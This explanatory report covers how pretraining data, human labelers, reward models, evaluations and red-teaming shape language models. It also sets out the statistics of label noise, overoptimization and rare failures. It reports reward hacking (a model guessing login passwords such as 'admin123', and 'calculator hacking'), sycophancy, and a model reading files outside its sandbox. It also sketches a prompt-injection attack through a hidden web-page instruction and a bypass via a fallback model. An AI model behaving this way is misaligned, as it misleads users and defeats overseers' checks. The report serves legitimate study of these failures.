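# Why the quality of AI models depends on training data, human evaluation and red-teaming, and how well human labelers catch errors

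## How data, human judgment and red-teaming enter the making of a model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. Developers shape a model's answers indirectly, through the text they train it on, people's judgments of its output, and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses. They don't write out rules for answering questions. Software carries out most of the steps, but people set its objectives, and their mistakes can end up in the finished product.

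OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the fullest public descriptions of the process. The company published it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them even when that was untrue or bad for them. The basic sequence has not changed much since. Documents from 2026 add detail on the training data and on the testing, which has become much more automated.

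### From raw text to a model that answers

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Software runs the model over a huge collection of documents and adjusts it, step by step, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the text for that model contains more than 10 trillion tokens. The text comes from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own web crawler, partner organisations, and the conversations of ChatGPT users, subject to their privacy settings. Earlier OpenAI models generated some of it. The company also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work.

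People choose the sources and decide what the filters should remove, but nobody can read 10 trillion tokens, so programs do the filtering. They delete duplicates, search for forbidden keywords, compare files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material, and run classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a single model with different safeguards, describes a similar mixture of web text, private datasets and AI-made text, with similar cleaning. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the training summary for their November successors is much the same. In these summaries neither company explains how its filters distinguish good pages from bad ones, so outsiders cannot judge the most consequential human decision at this stage.

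Pretraining gives a model nearly all its knowledge, but the resulting base model is awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues a text instead of answering it. If a user writes that she takes tablets for high blood pressure, has back pain and wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe, a base model might well continue with two more patients' questions, because that is what comes next on many web pages.

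Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. A labeler, a person paid to write, rate, compare or correct model answers, writes a good reply to the ibuprofen question. It might explain that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of the tablets, and advise her to check with a pharmacist before taking any. Software then adjusts the model to make similar replies more likely. The labeler decides what the ideal answer contains, how cautious it should be and how long. The model then automatically applies that style to thousands of questions for which no one wrote an answer, and nobody checks each case. Models can also write the examples. OpenAI describes its fine-tuning set as ideal responses written by humans or by existing models.

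### From a comparison to a reward

Writing example answers is slow, and it is usually easier to say which of two answers is better. So at the next stage the model produces two replies to the ibuprofen question and another labeler picks the better one. Her choice is a preference label. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction to language models for researchers, explains that developers then use thousands of these comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a score.

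The main model then writes answers to a large number of requests. The reward model scores them, and software adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A variant called direct preference optimization uses less computation. It omits the reward model and adjusts the main model directly from people's comparisons.

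If one of the two replies was correct but stiff, and the other was warm, long and wrong about the tablets, a labeler who knows no pharmacology may well choose the warm one. The reward model learns whatever pattern best predicts choices like hers and applies it to requests she never saw, including ones that have nothing to do with ibuprofen. Thousands of sound labels will outweigh a single mistake, but not a mistake that many labelers share. The reward model also has faults of its own. *What Broke & Why* warns that flattery and padding can raise an answer's score without improving the answer, and a model in training will drift towards anything that raises the score.

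For some tasks a program can check the result, by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. A labeler then doesn't have to judge each result, but people still have to write the task and decide what the program checks. If they choose the check badly, the model will be badly trained.

While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found a flaw in some of the practice tasks in which the model operated a simulated computer. These tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and the model could earn its reward by guessing common ones such as "admin123". Staff noticed this by reading training records by hand, then built a separate test from tasks without the flaw. Every Claude model in the comparison tried to get past the login in every run. A full audit found that around half of the computer-use tasks either rewarded some kind of cheating or left an opening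 for it, and Anthropic removed those tasks from future runs. Anthropic had checked new tasks before use by trying to cheat on them with models, but those models were older and too weak to find the tricks. It also had not rechecked old tasks after improving its methods.

In practice, a laboratory combines several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, the company's written statement of how its models should behave. People choose the rewards and how much each one counts, and OpenAI says these choices shape the model's final behaviour. This use of human judgment is easy to overlook because it involves no labeling.

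### Testing, release and monitoring

A trained model is only a candidate for release. In 2025 OpenAI put each candidate through several kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. People write or choose the questions, and the scoring is largely automatic.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk with the model and form an opinion of it.
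- Safety evaluations concentrate on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and a bad result can block a release.
- For the most advanced models and for risky new products, red-teamers inside and outside the company look for ways to break the safeguards.
- In an A/B test a small group of real users gets the new model, and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of everyone else.

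After all this, people decide whether to launch.

The ibuprofen question could come up at any of these points. An offline evaluation might include it with a list of facts that a good answer must contain. An expert tester might ask it in a worried tone, then push back on the answer to see whether the model abandons it. A red-teamer would go further, perhaps by setting up a pharmacy web page with hidden instructions to recommend a certain supplement instead, then asking the model to read the page. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads divert it from the user's task. If the attack works, the developers can add examples of it to the training data or build a filter against it, then test again.

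Much of this work no longer needs a person at every step. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. Expert and outside testers also looked for gaps in other ways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions both human and automated red-teaming, along with retests against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

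In Anthropic's main behavioural test for Mythos 5.1, people and AI models share the work. The test starts from about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. An AI investigator plays each one out against the model under test, in about 4,100 sessions altogether. An AI judge, a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a person, then scores the results on several dozen scales. The whole assessment produced tens of thousands of transcripts, and experts read only hundreds of them themselves.

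Developers keep checking models after release. OpenAI runs automatic monitors for misbehaviour wherever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, such as a browser or a code editor. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on model training, safeguards during use, independent outside testing and monitoring after launch.

### Three meanings of quality

A "better" model can mean one with more ability on tasks, behaviour closer to what was intended, or more resistance to attack. Ability on tasks means getting things right, such as knowing how ibuprofen interacts with blood-pressure tablets. Behaviour as intended means using that ability as developers and users would want, such as warning about the interaction even when the warning is unwelcome, or admitting uncertainty. Resistance to attack means that the model keeps behaving well when someone tries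 to make it misbehave.

Ability, alignment and resistance to attack can move in different directions within a single release. Anthropic's September 2026 model beat its predecessor on most tests of ability, but it scored slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5, which was already on the market. Its resistance to attack compared with Opus 5 depended on the test. In one outside benchmark of prompt injection, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time, against 4.8% for Opus 5. In a coding test, an automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, against 2.68% for Opus 5.

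An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works, and the two can differ greatly. In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, but at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. A stronger version of the attacker, tested against the same model, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and 38 scenarios. None of these attacks worked on the new model itself. They all went through an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, which took over whenever a cybersecurity filter flagged a request, so the filter gave attackers a way around the new model's defenses.

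### The people who judge

Four groups of people judge a model, each in a different way. Labelers make many small decisions, mostly about single answers, that feed directly into training. Expert testers are few, but they know what the developers intended and can follow up a hunch without a set question. Their impressions are hard to weigh against test scores. Red-teamers look for inputs that make the model fail, regardless of how it behaves on average. Ordinary users see far more of the model than the other groups combined, and they use it on problems that matter to them. They mostly judge an answer by whether they liked it, so a woman who has just been told that her ibuprofen is safe to take may give the answer a thumbs-up whether or not it is true.

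Data work, human evaluation and red-teaming overlap. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data-work companies to choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing, so the same person may work as both a labeler and a red-teamer. User ratings can also serve both as a reward during training and as evidence in an A/B test before launch. The test then measures the same user approval that training rewarded, so a model that has learned to please users will pass.

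### Why failures can stay hidden

A test measures only what someone thought to test. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025, it had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, so good scores on its other evaluations did not show whether the model was sycophantic. Adding a sycophancy test afterwards helps with that failure but not with the next unforeseen one.

Anthropic is fairly open about the same problem. Outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sealed environment. The company's list of likely blind spots includes very long tasks, groups of models working together, languages other than English, and simulations that the model can recognize as unrealistic. Testing more scenarios could cover some of these.

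Rare behaviours are a harder problem. The file-reading incident happened once in thousands of trials, and a smaller test would probably have missed it. Anthropic concedes that some behaviours are too rare to pin down with any feasible number of test sessions. When millions of people use a product, even very rare behaviours will reach somebody.

Researchers have several kinds of evidence about how much the human contributions matter. They can work out in theory what effects wrong labels and rare failures should have under stated assumptions. Training experiments change the data or the feedback and hold the rest fixed, so they give the best evidence about cause, though often on models smaller than those in public use. Experiments on human and AI judges measure how many errors each catches, red-teaming contests measure how well particular attackers do against particular defences, and audits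 count the mistakes in existing labels. Labelers' own reports and the histories of released models are less controlled, but they come from real working conditions.

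## What theory predicts about wrong labels and rare failures

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward r, and makes the chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

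This is the logistic function. A reward difference of zero means an even split, and a difference of 2.20 means labelers choose A 90% of the time. Inverting the function converts a preference rate p into a reward difference of ln(p / (1 − p)). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a search for the rewards that make the labelers' actual choices most probable.

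A labeler who finds answer B slightly worse than answer A and one who finds B dangerous both choose A, so a single label gives little information about how much better A is. The reward model has to estimate that gap from how often people choose A in similar comparisons. In some datasets, labelers also rate how much better the preferred answer is. Afsharrad and colleagues derive a training rule for these graded labels, and the resulting models predict the strength of a preference to within one step of the scale about 85% of the time.

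### Random errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose that careful labelers prefer the accurate but stiff reply about ibuprofen to the warm and wrong one 90% of the time. Suppose also that a share e of all labels then comes out reversed, because someone misread the question or clicked the wrong button. A recorded vote for the accurate reply is either a real vote for it that survived or a vote against it that flipped, so the observed rate is

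p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.25, this comes to 0.70, which lowers the fitted reward gap from 2.20 to 0.85. An error rate of 25% is plausible. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates of more than 25% noise in a popular public set of preference labels.

The accurate reply still scores higher as long as the flip rate e is below one half, because random flips then don't change the order of the two answers. At one half every comparison looks like a coin toss, and above it the order reverses. Even below one half, flips shrink the score gaps between answers, and large gaps shrink the most. With a quarter of the labels flipped, even an answer that everybody prefers gets only 75% of the recorded votes, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10. An answer that loses 99% of the time should score 4.60 below its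 rival, but it scores only 1.07 below, which is barely lower than an answer that loses 90% of the time. A disastrous answer and a merely poor one therefore get similar scores.

Flipped labels also make the comparisons inconsistent with each other. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the true reward gap between A and C is 4.39. After the flips, the A-to-B and B-to-C gaps add up to 1.69, but a direct comparison of A with C gives 1.07. No set of rewards fits all three comparisons, so training produces a compromise between them.

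A developer also can't estimate e from the votes alone. A 70% preference could mean that 10% of labelers hold the minority view and a quarter of the labels are flipped by mistake, or that 30% hold the minority view and no labels are wrong. To separate disagreement from error, a developer needs repeat labels from the same people or some questions with known answers.

More data can make up for random errors, but the amount needed rises steeply with the error rate. If a fraction e of binary labels is flipped at random, any lean away from a 50–50 split shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size. The number of labels needed to detect a lean grows with the inverse square of its size, so an error rate of 25% requires four times as many labels as clean data would, 40% requires 25 times as many, and 45% requires 100 times as many.

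Im and Li prove a more general result for direct preference optimization and similar methods, which don't use a reward model. They assume that the model's internal representations of requests form two clusters, and that the correct answer for one cluster is the wrong answer for the other. They also assume that each label is flipped independently with probability e, and that training stops well before the model fits its data. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model gets almost no new comparisons wrong unless e is within a small margin of one half, and this margin shrinks as the number of labels grows. When the clusters are less distinct, the data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², up to logarithmic factors, which agrees with the simple argument above.

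They then flipped up to half the labels in two real datasets and trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on each. The model stayed accurate with more flipped labels on the dataset whose two sides it already represented as far apart than on the other, which concerned a desire to remove safety precautions. The proof covers fixed sets of labels, not reinforcement learning, where new feedback arrives as the model changes.

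The proof depends heavily on the errors being random. Suppose labelers err on 8% of ordinary comparisons but on 70% of those between a warm, false reply and a dry, accurate one, and that such pairs make up 5% of the data. The overall error rate is then 11%, which looks harmless. But on the difficult pairs, the accurate reply gets only 34% of the votes and its reward gap turns negative. More labels from the same people would only reinforce the reward model's wrong ranking. Im and Li suggest using the average error rate for e when rates vary from label to label. This is safe only if the errors are not concentrated in a type of question that the model can distinguish from others.

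### What several labelers buy

One remedy for wrong labels is to have several people label each item and take the majority answer. If each labeler is right with probability c and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability c³ + 3c²(1 − c), or 3c² − 2c³. If each labeler is right 75% of the time, a majority of three is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of five about 90%.

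Labeling each pair several times and taking the majority is often inefficient for training data. By the inverse-square rule, four labels with a 25% error rate are worth one clean label. Majority labels from three people are wrong only 16% of the time, so about 2.1 of them match one clean label, but they require 6.3 individual judgments. If errors are purely random, a developer with a fixed budget does better by labeling more pairs once each. Repeated labeling makes more sense for a test set, where each label has to be right, or for identifying unreliable labelers and questions.

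A majority vote is also more reliable when its margin is larger. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority leading by d votes is right as 1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c)^d), where c is the chance that each voter is right. With five labelers who are each right 75% of the time, a 5–0 verdict is right 99.6% of the time, but a 3–2 verdict is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single labeler.

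Common training methods nevertheless treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, as Huang, Zong and colleagues point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). Their method alternates between inferring the true preferences from the votes and scoring each labeler's reliability against those preferences. Training gives contested pairs less weight, though never less than half the maximum. They report that this produces better-aligned models than standard training. But the method has no outside source of truth, so if most labelers share a mistake, it will rate them as the reliable ones.

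Majority voting helps less when labelers make the same mistakes. If three labelers all believe the same myth about ibuprofen, their majority vote on it is no more accurate than one labeler's answer. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), a study of AI stock-picking, models three voters with correlated errors. If each voter is right with probability c, the majority is right with probability 3c² − 2c³ when the correlation is zero, and with probability c when it is one. For voters who are right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time with no correlation, 79% with a correlation of 0.3, and 77% with 0.5. Even a moderate correlation therefore removes more than half of the nine-point gain from voting.

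Measurements on AI judges show how much accuracy a panel can lose when its members' errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the answer given by most of 100 human labelers as correct. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

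More refined ways of combining the votes, including the kind of reliability estimate that Huang and colleagues use, closed at most 11% of the shortfall. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. People did better on Kohli's measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. The comparison favors people somewhat, because a human majority determined the correct answers, and it used only short, simple texts. Labelers who judge long technical answers with the same instructions and the same gaps in their knowledge may make the same mistakes much more often.

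### Why pushing hard on an imperfect score lowers quality

A flawed reward model does most of its harm once software starts optimizing for its scores. In the simplest form of optimization, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n replies and the software keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The highest-scoring of 16 replies is probably good, but a pool of 60,000 contains some very odd replies that score highly because of the reward model's errors, and the software is likely to keep one of these.

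Ordinary noise in the score does not fully explain why quality falls under hard optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses the case where the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing a higher score then still raises quality on average, but by less than the score rises, and the shortfall is proportional to the noise's share of the variance. Quality falls only if the score is wrong in some other way, for example if it rewards a feature that goes with quality only within the usual range. Among ordinary replies, longer ones may be more complete, so the reward model learns to favour length. Hard optimization then produces replies far longer than any labeler saw, and the extra length makes them worse.

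To measure the effect without paying for huge numbers of human labels, Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimized against the small models and watched the gold score, which rose and later fell. They described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's:

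- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond twice that distance the optimized answers are worse than the model's original ones. Gao and colleagues chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Training reward models on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

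Overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train directly on preferences.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a clean rule for how much the amount of preference data matters, which the 2022 work did not find. In its simplified model, answers have normally distributed rewards, and the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimization gains nothing more from the labels and mostly exploits their gaps. Because the data limit depends on the logarithm of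 M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people, and the rule fitted closely. It still held approximately after they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. This result is only partly reassuring, because their noise flips labels independently and mostly between answers of nearly equal quality, where a mistake matters little. With noisy labels and the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted slightly better. They have not yet tested the rule on human preferences.

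### Rare failures and the rule of three

The number of tests limits how rare a failure developers can rule out. If a model fails in a share f of uses, the chance that n independent tests find no failures is (1 − f)^n, or roughly exp(−nf). This chance drops to 5% when nf is about 3. After n tests with no failures, a developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A model with no failures in 3,000 tests could still fail in 0.1% of uses, or a million times in a billion uses. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take three million tests with no failures.

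In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to safety benchmarks, crediting it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Testing a model on 520 harmful prompts gives useful information about failures that occur 1% of the time, but very little about rarer ones. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 520 prompts in 59% of attempts, and one that fails 0.05% of the time would do so in 77%, so a result with no failures does little to distinguish them.

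Skilled red-teaming can provide much stronger evidence of safety than benchmark prompts, because the strength of the evidence depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. If the campaign broke both kinds of model 90% of the time, its failure would be no evidence of safety. Testers can't tell which of these situations they are in from the attack success rate alone.

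Another way around the limit is to make rare failures more common during testing. Most tests sample one answer to each question, but a model that answers safely once may answer harmfully in the next few thousand tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then reweight the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model.

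Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from the riskiest test questions. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. They then plot the probabilities for the ten riskiest questions, on a suitable logarithmic scale, against how rare such risky questions are. The points tend to fall near a straight line, which they extend to forecast how risky the worst question in a far larger set would be. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They checked the method on sets up to a thousand times larger than the test, and assumed that the questions people ask after release are of the same kind as those in the test.

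That assumption is fragile. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can be much too low when real use includes a rare, risky kind of question that the test set lacks. They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, predicting the highest probability that a reply would open with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

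OpenAI has tried to make the test questions more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and let the unreleased model write the next reply. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, but one was 21 times too low. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed noticeably. They used about 1.3 million conversations. By the rule of three, even that many conversations without a failure could not rule out one that occurs once in 10 million.

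### What the calculations take as given

Someone has to decide what counts as a failure before any of these formulas applies. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a failure rate by the expected number of uses to predict incidents, then repeats the calculation with stricter and looser definitions of failure. One model in that comparison produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. People have to judge whether those answers are safety failures, because more sampling can't settle it.

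Failures that nobody has thought to test for, like the sycophancy in OpenAI's 2025 update, are even harder to find, because more tests of the wrong kind will not reveal them. Similarly, if everyone who checks the labels shares the labelers' false belief about ibuprofen, the measured share of wrong labels will be too low. We can use voting theory to describe the effect of a shared blind spot, but not to identify it.

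Williams and colleagues partly address this by having an automated auditor read the replayed conversations for misbehaviour not yet on any list. In a retrospective check, the auditor found a new way of gaming rewards that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", which the company could have caught before releasing GPT-5.1. The method still depends on the auditor recognizing a reply as bad. It also uses conversations with an older model, so it cannot examine tasks that users will attempt only after the new model is released.

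## Experiments that change the quality of pretraining data

To find out how much the quality of pretraining text matters, researchers train the same kind of model on different versions of the same web text and compare the results. Cleaning the text clearly helps in small and medium-sized training runs, but researchers disagree about whether it will keep helping as the runs grow.

### What developers do to web text

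The first step is usually to remove duplicates. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model that anyone can download, reports that removing exact copies cut the initial 245 billion web pages to 97 billion. Software finds exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each page's text. Fuzzy deduplication also catches near-copies, such as one press release on two sites.

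Rule-based filters delete pages that fail simple tests. One common rule requires at least two occurrences of words such as "the" and "with". Others limit repeated lines, drop lines that don't end in a punctuation mark, or delete pages that contain a word from a blocklist. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online resistance to AI, ran recent Common Crawl pages through two well-known public sets of filters, FineWeb and C4. Of the pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived the FineWeb filters and 46.8% survived the C4 filters.

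To build a classifier-based filter, developers choose a small collection of text that they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. They then score every page with the classifier and keep the top fraction. DCLM-Baseline, a public dataset that appears in several of the experiments below, was built with rules, deduplication and a classifier, which together kept only 1 or 2% of the raw text.

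Developers can also have a language model rewrite pages as clearer prose, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. Finally, they decide how much of each kind of text to use. Beam's training text was about 40% web pages, 35% code and 24% science and technical material. Reflection AI used the code 2.3 times on average, but only part of the non-English web text.

### What filters get wrong

One bad threshold in a rule-based filter can remove a whole category of text. Reflection AI ran a standard set of rules over the mathematics, code and science web pages it had selected for Beam. The rules would have deleted 80–88% of the text in each subject, or about 1.8 trillion tokens, because formulas and code don't look like ordinary prose.

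*CuraWeb* (2026), a paper on another web dataset, found the same problem by checking samples of each rule's decisions, partly by hand. One rule deleted pages in which letters made up less than 80% of the characters. *CuraWeb* lowered that limit to 26%, loosened two other rules and dropped five.

Filters also let nonsense through. Some website owners set traps that feed AI crawlers endless pages of randomly generated text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that these pages passed the DCLM filters more often than ordinary web pages. They were all in English, so they passed the language check, and the classifier then accepted them about as often as real pages. A human reader would probably reject them within a few sentences.

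Filters meant to reduce harm can remove some groups from the data more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. A blocklist of offensive words removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. For people of post-colonial origin, which includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Two of the three toxicity classifiers also removed mentions of women at clearly higher rates than mentions of men, though always below 1%.

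At these rates, the blocklist would lower women's share of the mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to about 21.2%. Quality filters removed far more text and had the opposite effect. One filter, which kept pages similar to those popular on Reddit, removed 44.6% of the sentences about Western men and 33.1% of those about Western women, which would raise women's share to nearly 25%. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions and did not train models, so the effect on a model's answers is unknown.

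### A formula for the value of data

Researchers often summarize training experiments with a scaling law:

Loss = A·D^−α + B·N^−β + E

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. D is the number of training tokens, and N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The first term is the loss from limited data, and the second is the loss from a limited model. E is the loss remaining with unlimited data and an unlimited model, because text is not perfectly predictable. A and B set the size of the first two terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink.

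Cleaner data might lower A, which helps immediately, but it might also lower α, which hurts as D grows. In an invented example with D in millions of tokens, a clean dataset has a data term of 4·D^−0.25 and a raw one has 8·D^−0.30, with everything else equal.

| Training tokens | Data term, clean set | Data term, raw set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.400 | 0.505 |
| 1 trillion | 0.126 | 0.127 |
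| 10 trillion | 0.071 | 0.064 |
| 100 trillion | 0.040 | 0.032 |

The two terms are equal when D^0.05 = 2, which gives D = 2^20 (in millions of tokens), or about 1.05 trillion tokens. The clean set is better below that point and worse above it. A researcher who tested both sets with 10 billion tokens would see a large advantage for the clean set and no sign that it reverses with more data.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in real data. They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering the text and 9 by having a model rewrite it. They then trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens, and fitted the scaling law to each dataset separately. As in the invented example, datasets with a larger coefficient on the data term also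 tended to have a larger exponent, which makes the term shrink faster as data is added. An early stage of filtering gave a coefficient of 1,537 and an exponent of 0.23. Further filtering and the removal of exact copies reduced these to 157 and 0.16.

The curves for different datasets often crossed, so the best dataset in a small run was not always the best in a larger one. The ranking also depended on whether compute, data or model size was limited. Pages with a high PageRank, a score based on links from other pages, made better training text than pages with a low one, but training on only the high-ranked pages did not beat training on all of them. Mixtures of rewritten and natural text beat either kind alone, and the best proportions changed with the amount of compute.

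In their largest claim, Ardalani and colleagues estimate that removing exact copies reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss a hundredfold, even though 83% of the data remained. I would treat the hundredfold figure as very rough.

They also estimate that fuzzy deduplication reduces the compute needed 300-fold compared with no deduplication and tenfold compared with exact deduplication, which would imply that exact deduplication reduces it only 30-fold. The fitted curves are so flat that a 40% cut in the reducible part of the loss is equivalent to a hundredfold reduction in compute, so a small error in the fit greatly changes these estimates.

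### Why classifier filters raise test scores

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation that classifier filters work by finding web pages that resemble the good examples. They filtered a public web dataset using several different collections of good examples, kept smaller and smaller shares of it, and trained models with 350 million parameters on what remained. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on a test of school science questions. But for most of the collections, the models' predictions of the good examples themselves first improved and then worsened as filtering became stricter. With two collections, the strictest filters led to worse predictions than no filter.

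This happens because the classifier's score depends on how common a kind of page is among the good examples divided by how common it is on the web. Suppose chatty explanations make up 20% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while worked exam answers make up 1% of the good examples and 0.01% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 100, so a strict filter keeps the exam answers and discards the explanations, even though the explanations are far more typical of the good examples. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed the pattern by splitting one collection into tenths by score. Stricter filtering improved predictions of the top tenth and made predictions of the bottom tenth much worse.

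It can help when a filter selects text that differs from its good examples. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the top 20% of the web text, which was plenty to train on, and a model trained on it scored 50.1%. They then used this text as the good examples for a second filter and kept the top 1%. A model trained on that scored 53.8%. They conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text, and advise against trying to isolate a tiny "golden" subset.

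Part of the gain may come from a closer match between the training data and the test. The best collection of good examples in their experiments was the set of science questions itself. Leo Gao had already found, in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), that aggressive filtering can lower a model's scores on a wide range of tasks. He suspected that such filtering overoptimizes the classifier's score, an imperfect proxy for quality, as can happen with reward models.

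### Repeating the good text

Nait Saada and colleagues always had enough filtered text to avoid repeating any. Developers of large models don't have enough, and a strict filter may force them to train on the same pages many times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, a more loosely filtered dataset about ten times as large. Both use the same number of training tokens and the same compute.

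Ten passes over a small sample of DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over RefinedWeb, but only after a change to the training method. In models with 12.6 billion parameters, the ten passes at first gave an average score of 48.9 on 22 tasks, compared with 55.0 for the same amount of fresh DCLM text. Fang and colleagues then doubled the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorization, and the score rose to 52.3. They warn that the result may not hold when data is much scarcer than compute. A few passes over RefinedWeb, which is less strictly filtered, would then probably beat a great many over DCLM-Baseline.

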